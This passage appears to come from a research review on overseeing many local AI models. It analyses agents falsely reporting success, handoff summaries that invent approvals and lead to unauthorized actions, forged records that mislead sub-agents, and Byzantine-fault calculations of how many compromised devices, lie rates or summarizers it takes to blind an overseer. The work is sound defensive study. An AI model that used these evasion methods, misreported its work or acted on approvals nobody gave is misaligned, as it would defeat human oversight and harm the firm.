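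Advani also reports that judges scored only 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence against them. Every run in that test had failed, with the agent falsely claiming success in half of them and honestly reporting failure in the rest. A judge that correctly rated every run as a failure would also have scored about 0.5.

### Approvals that nobody gave

A report can also misstate what an assistant was allowed to do, as happens in the summaries that long-running assistants write for themselves. When an assistant fills its context, the amount of text it can consider at once, many systems have it summarize its work, delete most of the history and continue from the summary. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, measured how often these handoff summaries contain permissions or restrictions that the record doesn't support.

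Each of Chu's invented office and coding tasks came with a ledger listing which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. Software flagged possible errors in the summaries, and two copies of Claude Opus 5.5 compared the flagged summaries with the ledger. Chu counted an error only if both copies confirmed it. The table gives the results for four models on the same tasks. The first two models are small enough to run on a well-equipped laptop.

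| Model | Summaries | With a false restriction | With a false approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,044 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1,094 | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,126 | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,076 | 1.7% | 0.9% |

The true rates are probably higher, because the Claude readers saw only the flagged summaries. Two people who checked small samples also found more errors than the Claude readers had. A larger model made fewer errors in the gpt-oss family but not in the Qwen family.

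Chu traced 42 false approvals to their likely sources. In 18 cases, someone had given approval and later withdrawn it. In one of these, the approver agreed to a change and withdrew his approval two steps later, but according to the summary he had approved it with a condition. In another 21 cases, someone without the authority to approve an action had said that it didn't need approval.

The payroll report resembles those 21 cases. The phrase "After finance director's approval" presents an outsider's message as an established fact, and the overseer does not receive the message itself.

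Chu tested whether a false approval in a summary affects what the model does next. Chu restored each task to the moment of the summary and let the model continue from there four times, then repeated this with the false sentences replaced by neutral filler. Across 30 summaries, the number of runs with an unauthorized action fell from 24 of 120 to 7 of 120. Replacing other sentences instead left the number almost unchanged, at 25. When the model had the full history instead of the summary, it took no unauthorized actions.

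The evidence for this effect is limited. Chu decided to combine two sets of 15 summaries only after seeing the results, and neither set was statistically significant by itself. The improvement came from 10 summaries, all written by gpt-oss-20b, on four types of task. In a later set, unauthorized actions fell from 17 to 11 of 48 runs, which could easily be chance (p = 0.63). False approvals probably cause some unauthorized actions, but these results can't show how many.

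Chu's main test, planned in advance, tested whether false restrictions lead the next model to ask for permission it doesn't need. Replacing the restrictions with filler reduced the number of runs with such a request only from 126 to 119 of 148, which was not significant (p = 0.58). A follow-up on new tasks found a larger drop, from 121 to 106 of 156 (p = 0.027), but the result depended on a few types of task.

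When Chu replaced the false restrictions with the true permissions, only 43 of the 148 runs in the main test included a request. In many of these tasks, the summary had also left out which action was allowed, and deleting the false sentence did not supply that information. An overseer has the same problem when it discards a doubtful claim in a report, because doing so does not recover what the log contained.

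Changing one sentence in the instructions prevented most false restrictions. Chu replaced "Some actions need approval" with a sentence explaining that only the rules or the user's request can create such a requirement. On new tasks, the share of summaries with false restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, a highly significant result in a test planned in advance. The models still requested approval about as often when the ledger did require it. In a firm with unwritten rules, the new sentence might discourage necessary requests.

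These percentages don't apply directly to the firm, because Chu built each task around a tempting action that the rules did not allow. But even if only one in 1,000 of the firm's reports contained a false approval, that would be 1,000 such reports a day, ten times the number of harmful events.

### Health checks that pass while users meet errors

Cloud engineers use the term *gray failure* for a system that appears healthy while it fails its users. The automatic monitor and the user observe different things, and only the user encounters the errors. According to *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), a 2017 paper by Peng Huang and others identified gray failure as the cause of most cloud incidents. *Orchestrating Cross Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* (2025) describes gray failures as a constant feature of production clouds.

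Huang, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*, describe a failure in ZooKeeper, software that coordinates groups of servers. The lead server kept exchanging *heartbeats*, regular messages that confirm a machine is running, while the programs that relied on it could not save any data. A local model could fail in a similar way. *MeshHeal* (2026) describes AI agents that still give valid responses but have become worse at some tasks. Checking that reports arrive on time and in the right format would not detect this decline.

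To detect gray failures, Huang and colleagues built Panorama, a system that collects the errors programs encounter when they send requests to one another. Panorama detected all 15 real gray failures that they reproduced, each in less than seven seconds. Existing detectors found only one of the 15 within five minutes.

Panorama needed special handling for requests that wait in a buffer. The sender may record a success as soon as the buffer accepts a request, even if the program that should process it has failed. An assistant makes a similar mistake if it reports an email as delivered while it is still in the outbox.

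Language models can also turn an error into a plausible story. Wu ran a personal assistant that carried out about 40 scheduled jobs, and over eight weeks documented 22 failures that its automated checks had missed. In one, a malformed character caused a chain of errors, and a language model received the error messages in place of the notes it was supposed to analyze. The model wrote a confident account of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face, which the assistant sent to the user in a routine digest. In an ordinary gray failure, the monitor receives no sign of the error, but in this case the user also received a false explanation.

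Another of Wu's failures lasted 60 days. The operating system was blocking backups to an external disk, and it also blocked some of the tools Wu used to investigate. These tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. Similarly, a local model without permission to read a log could send the same report as one that read the log and found nothing. The firm's reports should therefore show whether the model found nothing or was unable to look.

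Someone reading the assistant's output eventually noticed about 70% of the failures Wu studied. Wu deliberately excluded failures that automated checks had caught, so this figure doesn't show that people are generally better than the checks at finding errors. The failures all come from a single system, and Wu classified them with help from the AI that had helped build it.

Users are less likely to notice deliberate harm than gray failure. A customer whose refund never arrives will complain, and a program that can't save its data will record an error, but a forged payroll approval causes no complaint or error.

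## Can a strong overseer make up for a weak reader?

A weak model can honestly repeat a false statement because it doesn't notice anything wrong. A much more capable overseer might still notice the problem. Wang and Mannby tested this by planting forged records in files that AI agents search for answers. In their experiments, a strong model, the *orchestrator*, delegates work to another model, the *sub-agent*, which does the work and reports back. The firm's overseer and local models have roughly the same relationship, though these experiments involved no devices.

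### Looking for answers among forged records

In each of the 180 tasks, the models chose between two possible answers to a factual question about a fictional story, such as who designed a treaty. Because Wang and Mannby made up the stories, the models couldn't answer from memory and had to search a store of files. One genuine file gave the right answer, and one or more forged files supported the wrong one. In the basic setup, the store held one forged file and 12 genuine ones. The largest attack put five forged files in a store of 35.

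Wang and Mannby always left the genuine record in place. Except in one control version, they also gave the forgeries two deliberate flaws that a careful reader could notice, one of which was missing provenance.

A *harmful revision* occurs when a model answers a question correctly without the forged record but gives the record's false answer once it is in the store. This measure excludes questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

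The agents ran in three *harnesses*, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands. Two were commercial coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The third was a reference harness of about 200 lines that Wang and Mannby wrote themselves. In Claude Code, Opus 5 was the orchestrator and the cheaper Haiku 4.5 read the files. In Codex, GPT-5.6-sol delegated to GPT-5.6-terra. Wang and Mannby made Opus 5 delegate by removing its file tools. Codex has no setting for removing them, so they told the orchestrator to delegate and checked that it did.

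Wang and Mannby describe the cheaper sub-agent as the default in both products, which overstates how common it is. According to Anthropic's release notes (2026), Claude Code's built-in search agent stopped running on Haiku around the start of July and now uses the main session's model, up to Opus. Anthropic's current documentation presents Haiku as a way to control costs. In Codex, sub-agents also inherit the main model unless the user chooses another, but OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6-terra for read-heavy scans and for reviewing large files. A firm with a lot of text to read would have good reason to choose the pairs that Wang and Mannby tested.

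### Reading alone and delegating

The table shows the number of harmful revisions for three kinds of forgery: a false annotation, the false claim repeated in several documents, and a combination of methods.

| Harness | Forgery | Strong model alone | Weak model alone | Strong model delegates to weak | Strong model delegates to equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | annotation | 1 of 180 | 22 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
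| Claude Code | combination | 1 of 180 | 136 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex | annotation | 0 of 180 | 58 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Reference | repetition | 0 of 540 | not run | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

In these four tests, the strong models made two harmful revisions in 1,080 runs when they read the files themselves. When a weaker model read the files for them, the rate rose to between 11% and 61%.

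The combined forgery had a similar effect in three other kinds of store: an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. The orchestrator made no harmful revisions in the 59 runs where it worked alone, but made 32 in the 60 runs where it delegated.

Small differences in these counts mean little. When Wang and Mannby measured the same fact twice, the two results disagreed 13% of the time, so a system that failed on 20 facts was not clearly safer than a reader that failed on 22. But this disagreement is far too small to explain the jump from 1 to 75.

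The firm could do worse than Claude Code or Codex did, because Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6-terra are probably much more capable than a model that fits on an ordinary laptop. In the reference harness, where the sub-agents included older models such as GPT-4o mini, the five weak pairings failed on 92 to 148 of the 180 facts.

### Is the weak reader to blame?

Delegating changes more than which model reads the files, so Wang and Mannby added three controls.

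- **Clean store.** The orchestrator delegated as before, but the store contained no forgery. Neither product gave a wrong answer on any of the 180 facts, so delegation did not cause errors by itself.
- **Same tier.** The sub-agent was the same model as the orchestrator. The last column of the table shows that harm almost disappeared, although the forgery was still there and the orchestrator still worked from a report.
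- **Matched brief.** An orchestrator writes its own instructions and tends to ask the sub-agent to summarize the store, while a model reading alone has to choose between two names. This control gave the sub-agent the same prompt as the model reading alone. Wang and Mannby could run it only in the reference harness, and they give no results for it.

The same-tier control partly makes up for the missing results. In that control, a sub-agent as strong as the orchestrator also worked from the orchestrator's instructions and caused almost no harm. The instructions alone therefore can't explain the failures, though a weak model may do worse with an open request for a summary than with a choice between two names.

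Wang and Mannby also report that harm rose steadily as the sub-agent got weaker. Their data support a difference between sub-agents weaker than the overseer and those equal to it, but not a finer ranking. The worst results came from gpt-oss-20b, which is generally more capable than another sub-agent, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so general ability may be a poor guide to how carefully a model treats a suspicious record.

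How a report arrives also affects whether a model trusts it. Wang and Mannby gave models the same false report in two ways. The models accepted it in 102 of 120 cases when it arrived as the result of a sub-agent's work, and in 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from a fellow agent. The firm's overseer would receive reports through an official channel, so it may be more likely to trust them.

### What the handoff removed

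Claude Code records what a sub-agent sends back, so Wang and Mannby could read the reports that Opus 5 received. With the combined forgery, Opus 5 noted the missing provenance in all 180 runs in which it opened the forged file itself, but Haiku 4.5's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180 runs.

Harm was much more common when the report left this out. It followed 54 of the 84 reports that omitted the missing provenance and 21 of the 96 that mentioned it. The overall rate is the sum of the two parts:

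harm rate = P(mentioned) × P(harm | mentioned) + P(omitted) × P(harm | omitted)

= (96/180 × 21/96) + (84/180 × 54/84) ≈ 12% + 30% = 42%

If the omission caused the whole difference, mentioning the missing provenance in every report would have lowered the harm rate to about 22%, or 39 facts instead of 75. Opus 5 failed on only one fact when it read the files. A warning in a report had less effect than the flawed record itself, so the orchestrator also contributed to the harm.

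The annotation test makes it doubtful that the omission was the main cause. Haiku 4.5's reports failed to mention that provenance was missing even more often, in 125 of 180 runs. Only 16 of those 125 runs led to harm, compared with 4 of the 55 in which the report mentioned it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). A report can omit the sign of forgery and still give the right answer, for example because the sub-agent believed the genuine record.

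Wang and Mannby suggest another explanation, that delegation removes the opportunity to verify. In the combined test, Opus 5 used tools in an average of 6.3 turns when it read the store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. An orchestrator may come across the contradiction between files if it opens several of them, but it has less reason to look further when it receives a finished answer.

They call this a hypothesis because delegation changed both the number of turns and what the orchestrator saw. To separate the two, they would have to keep delegation fixed while requiring or forbidding a single check of the original record, and they have not run that test. In Claude Code, Opus 5 had also lost its file tools, so it could not have opened the record. The firm's overseer is in a similar position, but in normal use Opus 5 would keep its tools and could check a report that looked odd. The measured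 rates may therefore be too high for ordinary use of the product.

The attack did not transfer to a code repository. Wang and Mannby point out that an agent can verify a claim in a repository with one search command, which fits their hypothesis. Coding agents may also be more familiar with repositories than with archives of invented history, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

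### One misled worker and five aggregators

In a separate simulation, a live attacker tried to mislead a *worker* model, which then reported its conclusion in writing to an *aggregator*. The aggregator never received the attacker's messages or the source. Wang and Mannby tested five aggregators, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, on 150 to 180 questions each.

When the worker was honest, the aggregators made no errors in 780 trials. The attacker fooled the worker in 757 of 780 attacked trials, and the aggregators repeated the error in 751 of them. When Wang and Mannby also gave the aggregators the source, none gave a wrong answer in 780 trials, although the attacker fooled the worker as often as before.

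The 751 errors are weak evidence about the aggregators' judgment. Each aggregator had to answer a question about an invented story using only one report. Under the data processing inequality, it could not recover information the report had lost, so it could do no better than accept the report or decline to answer. The result with the source included is more informative, because the same models could resolve the conflict once they could check the report against it.

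Weaker models also benefited from access to the source. In another simulated test, an apparent expert made a false claim and gave a citation for it. Haiku 4.5 accepted the claim in 112 of 180 cases when Wang and Mannby withheld the source, and in none when the source stayed visible. Of 13 models, only GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim with the source visible. A small reader may therefore resist a false claim quite well when the contradicting record appears alongside the claim, but a local model that reads a log one chunk at a time often won't have that record in view.

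### Does it help to be suspicious?

Wang and Mannby compared several defenses in a real harness, with 40 runs each. Without a defense, 15 of the 40 runs ended in a harmful revision.

| Defense | Harmful revisions |
|---|---|
| None | 15 of 40 |
| A verifier makes the sub-agent quote the original record | 3 of 40 |
| A verifier knows only that the store may be unreliable | 1 of 40 |
| The orchestrator reads the record itself | 0 of 40 |

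Suspicion alone worked about as well as requiring a quotation. Wang and Mannby conclude that quoting the source was not what made the defense work, but 40 runs are too few to show that the two defenses are equally good. The 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is about 2% to 20% with quotation and under 1% to 13% with suspicion, so one could be several times as effective as the other.

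The simulated tests gave a similar result for most models. A verifier that quoted the source prevented every harmful revision in three models. One that just asserted the right answer worked about as well for two of them but less well for GPT-4o mini.

In this experiment, the original record was always right and every record that challenged it was forged, so a verifier could have scored perfectly by rejecting every challenge. In a real archive, many corrections are genuine, and a firm's finance director does approve most payroll transfers. To judge this defense, the firm would also need to know how often the verifier rejects true records.

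Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) measured that drawback in a different setting in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*. They asked groups of three copies of a model questions about common sense, general knowledge and morality, and gave some or all of the copies a misleading passage. Adding one sentence to warn that the information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 percentage points when the copies voted on the answer. When the passage was true, the warning did not significantly reduce accuracy under voting.

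That is encouraging, but those models could often fall back on their own knowledge. The firm's overseer has no independent knowledge of whether the finance director approved a particular transfer. It is also already suspicious because its job is to look for harm, so the same warning may help it less. Being suspicious also doesn't give it the sender's address if the report left that out.

### Is the weakest agent the limit?

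Wang and Mannby's experiments support the claim that a weak reader can expose a system to forgeries that the strong model would have caught on its own. This is narrower than their conclusion that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent.

The strong model does not catch every forgery. Opus 5 accepted a forged correction notice on 31 of the 180 facts when it read alone and on 128 when it delegated to Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.6-sol accepted the same kind of notice on 172 facts alone and on 180 when it delegated. In the control version without the two flaws, Opus 5 failed on 175 facts alone and 173 with a sub-agent. The two harmful revisions in 1,080 runs therefore come from tests in which the strong model happened to do well. If an attacker sent the payroll approval from the finance director's real account, the overseer might accept it even if it read the whole log.

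The system was also sometimes clearly safer than its weak reader. Against the combined forgery, Haiku 4.5 reading alone failed on 76% of the facts, while Opus 5 working from Haiku 4.5's reports failed on 42%. That is roughly halfway between the two models' results when each read alone. Some of the improvement may come from the different instructions Haiku 4.5 received as a sub-agent rather than from Opus 5.

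Even where the totals were close, the system and the weak reader failed on mostly different facts. Against the annotation in Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 alone failed on 22 facts and the system on 20, but only five facts were in both groups. The overlap exceeded chance only in Codex. Random variation between runs probably explains part of the mismatch, and the change in instructions could explain more. Testing a local model alone would therefore give the firm a rough idea of how often the system might fail, but not of which events it would miss.

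The weakest agent is also hard to identify. In a simulated test of 18 models, a forged document changed Opus 5's answer in 91% of cases and Haiku 4.5's in 26%. When a fellow agent simply asserted the wrong answer, Opus 5 changed its answer in 0% of cases and Haiku 4.5 in 28%. Across the 18 models, those that were better at resisting assertions tended to be easier to fool with documents (rank correlation −0.76). A strong model's readiness to follow evidence may help an attacker who can forge it. Wang and Mannby's results with real files depended on Opus 5 having both the genuine record and the forged one to compare.

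The weakest agent matters less when several agents can answer independently. Becker and colleagues found that when one of three copies had read the false passage, the other two could outvote it. Discussion among the copies never did significantly better than voting, and it did worse on moral questions because the misled copy persuaded others. Voting isn't possible on the firm's laptops because each has only one reader.

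### Weak readers without an attacker

When nobody has tampered with the evidence, a sub-agent's weakness can matter surprisingly little. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator whose sub-agents searched the web, ran code and read files. Their tasks included GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require such tools.

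| Size of sub-agents | GAIA score, orchestrator reasons first | GAIA score, no explicit reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 23.0% | 7.9% |
| 8 billion | 23.0% | 12.7% |
| 32 billion | 23.6% | 13.3% |

Żywot and colleagues conclude that the orchestrator's planning limits such systems more than the sub-agents' ability does. But reasoning also cut the average number of tool calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1, so the orchestrator may have depended less on its sub-agents. The system failed on more than three quarters of the questions in every configuration, and many of those failures may have been unrelated to how well the sub-agents read.

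The weak reader's size mattered much more in the summary tests by He and colleagues, but small readers were sometimes good enough there too. In a system that wrote research reports, several local models condensed the sources and one stronger model combined their findings. With local models as small as 3 billion parameters, the system reached 99% of a frontier model's score at 26% of what that model cost through a paid service.

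Whether a strong orchestrator can make up for a weak reader probably depends on how the reader fails. If the reader returns no answer, the orchestrator queries it again. But a reader that mistakes a forged record for a real one returns a clear answer, which gives the orchestrator little reason to send another query.

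## How many compromised devices does it take to blind an overseer?

The readers in Wang and Mannby's experiments were mostly honest models that a forged record had fooled. An attacker who controls a local model can dictate its reports without fooling it. The overseer then depends on other devices to contradict the false report. According to classical detection theory, this protection lasts until the attacker controls half of the devices. But the theory's assumptions often don't hold for the firm with 10,000 laptops, and one compromised laptop is enough to blind the overseer to many of the firm's events.

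### Byzantine nodes and the fusion center

A *Byzantine node* is a component of a distributed system that may send arbitrary false messages. The name comes from a 1982 thought experiment, which Chen, Kar and Moura (2018) retell in *The Internet of Things*. A group of generals, some of them traitors, must decide by messenger whether to attack a city. The loyal generals can still reach the right decision if fewer than a third of all the generals are traitors. The limit is that low because the generals have no trusted headquarters, so a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat.

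Sensor networks usually have a *fusion center*, which collects a report from each sensor, often a single bit, and makes the final decision. The firm's overseer does this job when many laptops report on the same thing. Suppose the same suspicious attachment arrives on 100 laptops, and each local model tells the overseer only whether the attachment looks harmful.

### Why the limit is one half

Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, work out how many compromised (Byzantine) devices would make such reports worthless. They assume that the devices make their mistakes independently, and that the fusion center is honest and knows what fraction of the devices lie, but not which ones.

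Let Pd be the probability that a device judges a harmful attachment to be harmful, and Pf the probability that it judges a harmless one to be harmful. Honest devices report their judgment, while a fraction *a* of the devices report the opposite. A randomly chosen device then reports harm with probability

(1 − a)Pd + a(1 − Pd) if the attachment is harmful

(1 − a)Pf + a(1 − Pf) if it is harmless

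Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap that the overseer has to work with:

gap = (1 − 2a)(Pd − Pf)

With Pd = 0.9, Pf = 0.1 and no laptops lying, the gap is 0.8. If 30% of the laptops lie, the overseer receives a report of "harmful" with probability 0.66 for a harmful attachment and 0.34 for a harmless one, so the gap shrinks to 0.32. If half of them lie, the gap is zero for any Pd and Pf. The overseer then receives the same mixture of reports for harmful and harmless attachments, so it can only guess from how common harmful attachments are, and if they are rare, it will clear everything.

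The next table shows what this means for a simple majority vote among 100 laptops.

| Laptops that lie | Average harm reports, harmful attachment | Average harm reports, harmless attachment | Vote is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | under 0.01% |
| 30 | 66 | 34 | under 0.01% |
| 40 | 58 | 42 | about 0.4% |
| 45 | 54 | 46 | about 9% |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

When fewer than half of the devices are compromised, adding more devices can make up for the false reports. With 1,000 laptops, of which 450 send false reports, a majority vote would almost never be wrong. When half are compromised, adding devices doesn't help if half of the new ones are compromised too.

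Compromised devices don't have to lie every time. Let *u* be the share of their "harmful" judgments that they report as harmless, and *v* the share of their "harmless" judgments that they report as harmful. The gap is then

gap = (1 − a(u + v))(Pd − Pf)

If an attacker controls 80% of the laptops and those laptops always lie, the overseer can recover the truth by believing the opposite of what most laptops report. To blind the overseer, the compromised laptops must instead lie 62.5% of the time, so that u + v = 0.625 + 0.625 = 1/0.8.

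The formula also shows that suppressing alarms is a weaker attack than lying in both directions. If compromised laptops never raise false alarms, v is zero and the gap closes only when the attacker controls every laptop. When half the laptops suppress alarms, a harmful attachment still produces about 45 harm reports and a harmless one about five. A majority vote would pass both as harmless, but an overseer that expected suppression could easily tell them apart by setting its threshold at 25.

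Setting that threshold requires a rough estimate of how many laptops send false reports. In *Asymptotic Analysis of Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data*, Kailkhura, Han and colleagues (2014) suggest planning for an upper bound. In a very large network, a rule designed for 30% of laptops sending false reports performs at least as well as predicted if the true share is lower.

### Giving reliable devices more weight

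The overseer can do better than a majority vote if it knows that some laptops are more reliable than others. Suppose a laptop's report is right with probability *p*, whether or not there is harm. The best rule adds up the reports, counting harm reports as positive and harmless reports as negative, each with the weight

weight = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A laptop that the firm has just inspected and found honest is right 90% of the time, so its weight is 2.2. An unchecked laptop from a group with 30% liars is right 66% of the time, so its weight is about 0.7. If one attachment in 10,000 is harmful, an attachment is more likely to be harmful than harmless once reports of harm outnumber reports of no harm by five among inspected laptops, or by 14 among unchecked ones.

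A laptop known to be right only 10% of the time has a weight of −2.2, so its reports, once reversed, are as useful as those of a laptop known to be right 90% of the time. Abrardo, Barni and colleagues (2015) use this in *Optimum Fusion of Possibly Corrupted Reports for Distributed Detection in Multi-Sensor Networks*. Their fusion center collects reports over a period before it decides, so it can identify the nodes that keep disagreeing with the rest and reverse their reports.

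In one simulation, ten nodes reported on ten successive events. When the fusion center was given the exact number of compromised nodes, which was four, its error rate was 0.1% if those nodes always falsified their reports and 1% if they did so at random half the time. Constant falsification had become the worse strategy for the attacker because it made the compromised nodes easier to identify.

However, when the fusion center knew only that each node had a 40% chance of being compromised, it made errors 27% of the time against nodes that always lied. That is almost exactly the chance that liars outnumber honest nodes, counting ties as half. From the reports alone, the fusion center can tell that the nodes fall into two groups, but it needs another source of information to know which group is honest.

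One trusted device can supply that information. *Distributed Detection in Tree Networks* (Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues, 2014) adds an *anchor*, a node that the fusion center knows to be honest, and counts how often every other node disagrees with it. With Pd = 0.9 and Pf = 0.1, an honest laptop would disagree with the anchor on 18% of shared events, and a laptop that always lies would disagree on 82%. After 25 events, the honest laptop would have about 5 disagreements and the liar about 20. This method works even when most devices lie.

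These methods identify devices that often send false reports. A thief who wants to hide one payroll transfer needs only one false report, and a laptop that reports everything else accurately would have nearly the same record as any other laptop.

### Why a median resists what a mean does not

A report can also be a number, such as a temperature or a count of exported files. In that case, how far a false report is from the true value matters as well as how many devices send one. Wagner's *Resilient Aggregation in Sensor Networks* (2004) gives the example of a building that turns on its air conditioning when the average temperature is too high. Someone who likes the cold can hold a cigarette lighter under one sensor. If eight sensors read 21 degrees and the heated one reads 201, the mean is 41 degrees, but the median is still 21.

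Wagner compares such rules by their *breakdown point*, the fraction of sensors an attacker can control before the error has no limit. The breakdown point is zero for the mean, since one sensor can move the mean as far as the attacker likes, and one half for the median. Dropping the highest and lowest 5% of readings and averaging the rest has a breakdown point of 5%. When nobody is attacking, the median is less accurate than the mean, with a typical error about 25% larger for normally distributed readings.

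With one-bit reports, the median is the majority vote. One-bit reports also limit how far each compromised device can change a total, so Wagner considers a count of them acceptable but a sum of unrestricted numbers insecure. For example, the firm's laptops could send daily counts to reveal a theft spread over 100 machines. If each laptop may report any number, one compromised laptop could make the total useless by sending an absurd figure. If each reports only whether it exported customer records that day, the thief has to falsify the reports of nearly 100 laptops to hide 100 extra exports.

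A median would not help there. With 10,000 laptops and 200 exports, the median laptop exports nothing, just as on a normal day. The median resists a few false reports because it ignores small minorities, so it also ignores the few laptops that correctly report something rare. Robust averages therefore suit conditions that most devices can observe, which excludes most of the firm's harmful events.

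### Compromising the middle of a tree

Wagner assumes that only a trusted base station combines the readings. In many networks, reports pass through intermediate nodes, which makes the network a tree. A large firm might create the same structure by having one model summarize each department's reports.

Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines*, say that a node *covers* itself and every node beneath it, because it can change all their reports before passing them on. They prove that the fusion center is blind once compromised nodes cover half of the network. Their example tree has 14 nodes, with two at the top, four below them and eight at the bottom. One top node covers seven nodes, so compromising it alone blinds the fusion center.

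In this model, the fusion center can't identify which node sent each bit. In 2014, Kailkhura and colleagues analyzed a version in which it can, and found that the attacker still needs only half of the nodes in the top layer. If the firm had 100 department summarizers with 100 laptops each, the attacker would need to compromise 50 summarizers, or about 0.5% of the 10,100 machines. If every laptop reported directly to the overseer, the attacker would need 5,000 laptops.

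Those numbers apply to a question that all the laptops can answer, such as whether an attachment is harmful. For an event on one laptop, a single compromised summarizer is enough to hide it, because information about the event reaches the overseer only through that summarizer. Each summarizer would handle 10,000 of the firm's million daily events, including on average one of the 100 harmful ones.

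In the 2014 model, an attacker with limited resources does better to compromise a parent node than its children, unless the parent takes more resources to compromise than all its children combined. A summarizer with 100 laptops beneath it would therefore have to be more than 100 times as hard to compromise as a laptop before the attacker preferred the laptops. That may be achievable, since the firm could run 100 summarizers on well-guarded servers much more easily than it could guard 10,000 laptops.

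The nodes in these models pass on each bit separately, whereas a summarizer writes new text. If laptops signed their reports, a node that only forwarded them could drop a report but couldn't change it unnoticed. The signature wouldn't cover a summary of the report, so the overseer would have to trust the summarizer or ask for the signed originals.

### Ten thousand copies of one model

The one-half limit assumes that devices make mistakes independently, but the firm's laptops all run the same local model. If the same attachment arrives on 100 laptops, the local models will probably all reach the same verdict. A Pd of 0.9 would then mean that all 100 laptops catch the same nine harmful attachments out of ten and all miss the tenth. A vote among the laptops would be no better than a single report, even if no attacker had compromised any of them.

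*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns about this kind of "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on one model fail on the same inputs. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how strongly errors coincide when language models answer forecasting questions. Between agents running the same model, the errors had a correlation of 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that *N* such agents are worth is

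effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

Ten agents are therefore worth about 1.4 independent ones, and by the same formula 10,000 would be worth about 1.5. A market of ten honest agents was right 67.6% of the time, no better than one agent alone at 70.2%. The firm's laptops might do better on questions where each one has different evidence, because some of their errors would then come from the evidence instead of the model.

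Using different models helps less than one might hope. The correlation between models from different families was 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

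Compromise can spread in the same way. The classical results take the number of Byzantine nodes as fixed, but *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that in practice it can change as an infection spreads or a tampered software component takes effect. For example, two firms might each have 10,000 laptops, with a 1% chance that any given laptop is compromised. In the first, attackers break into laptops one by one, so about 100 are compromised, and there is practically no chance that 5,000 are. In the second, the risk is that someone has tampered with the update that installs the local model, so there is a 99% chance that no laptops are compromised and a 1% chance that all 10,000 are.

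An attacker may not need to tamper with the update. If the attachment contains text that makes the local model report nothing unusual, it compromises every laptop that reads it. The fraction of compromised laptops then rises from zero to one for the event the attacker wants to hide. This follows from how prompt injection and shared software work, but the experiments described below do not test it.

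The firm could limit such an attack by installing different local models on different laptops. If it used two models in equal numbers, an attack that works on one of them would reach exactly half of the laptops, so a vote would not be enough. With three, the attack would reach a third, and the gap would be 0.27. Even with two, the overseer would detect that the laptops disagreed strictly according to which model they ran. It couldn't tell from the reports which model was right, but it would have a strong reason to request the attachment and read it.

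### Events that only one device sees

Most of the firm's events each involve only one laptop. When the assistant accepts a forged approval and sends the payroll file, only the local model on that laptop reads the log. If an attacker controls that model, 100% of the models reporting on the event are compromised, even if the other 9,999 laptops are uncompromised.

Chen and colleagues describe a condition from power grids that covers this case. A control center estimates the state of the grid from many meters and looks for inconsistent readings. It can detect an attack on up to *s* meters if removing any *s* meters would still leave enough to determine the state of the grid. For the payroll transfer, removing one laptop leaves no reports, so *s* is zero.

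The overseer can therefore use majority voting to reject false reports about a phishing campaign that reaches hundreds of mailboxes or a server that many laptops use. For a payroll transfer, it needs a second source of evidence, such as the mail server that delivered the approval.

### Faulty agents in teams of language models

In some experiments with teams of language models, hierarchies tolerated faulty members well, which might seem to contradict this. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, made one agent at a time faulty in six such teams. They either rewrote its job description so that the agent would make subtle mistakes, or inserted errors directly into its messages. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts, and the models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

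| Structure | How agents communicate | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | one agent directs or judges others, who also talk to each other | 5.5% |
| Flat | all agents talk to each other | 10.5% |
| Linear | each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchical systems, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault, but still ranks them as the most resilient.

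Huang and colleagues attribute the result to the top agent receiving several versions of the answer from agents that worked on the same task. The firm's overseer receives reports from 10,000 laptops, but it gets only one account of any single event, from the local model that read the log. For each event, the system is therefore a chain of two models, even though it looks like a hierarchy on an organization chart. The result for linear systems, which lost the most, is probably the better guide.

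Code that ran but did the wrong thing caused more damage than code with broken syntax, which other agents noticed more easily. In one case, the agents found a bug when the code had no comments, but accepted the same code after someone added a comment saying the bug had been fixed. Very obvious errors sometimes improved the result, because another agent asked for a correction that also fixed existing mistakes. A compromised local model would presumably avoid obvious errors.

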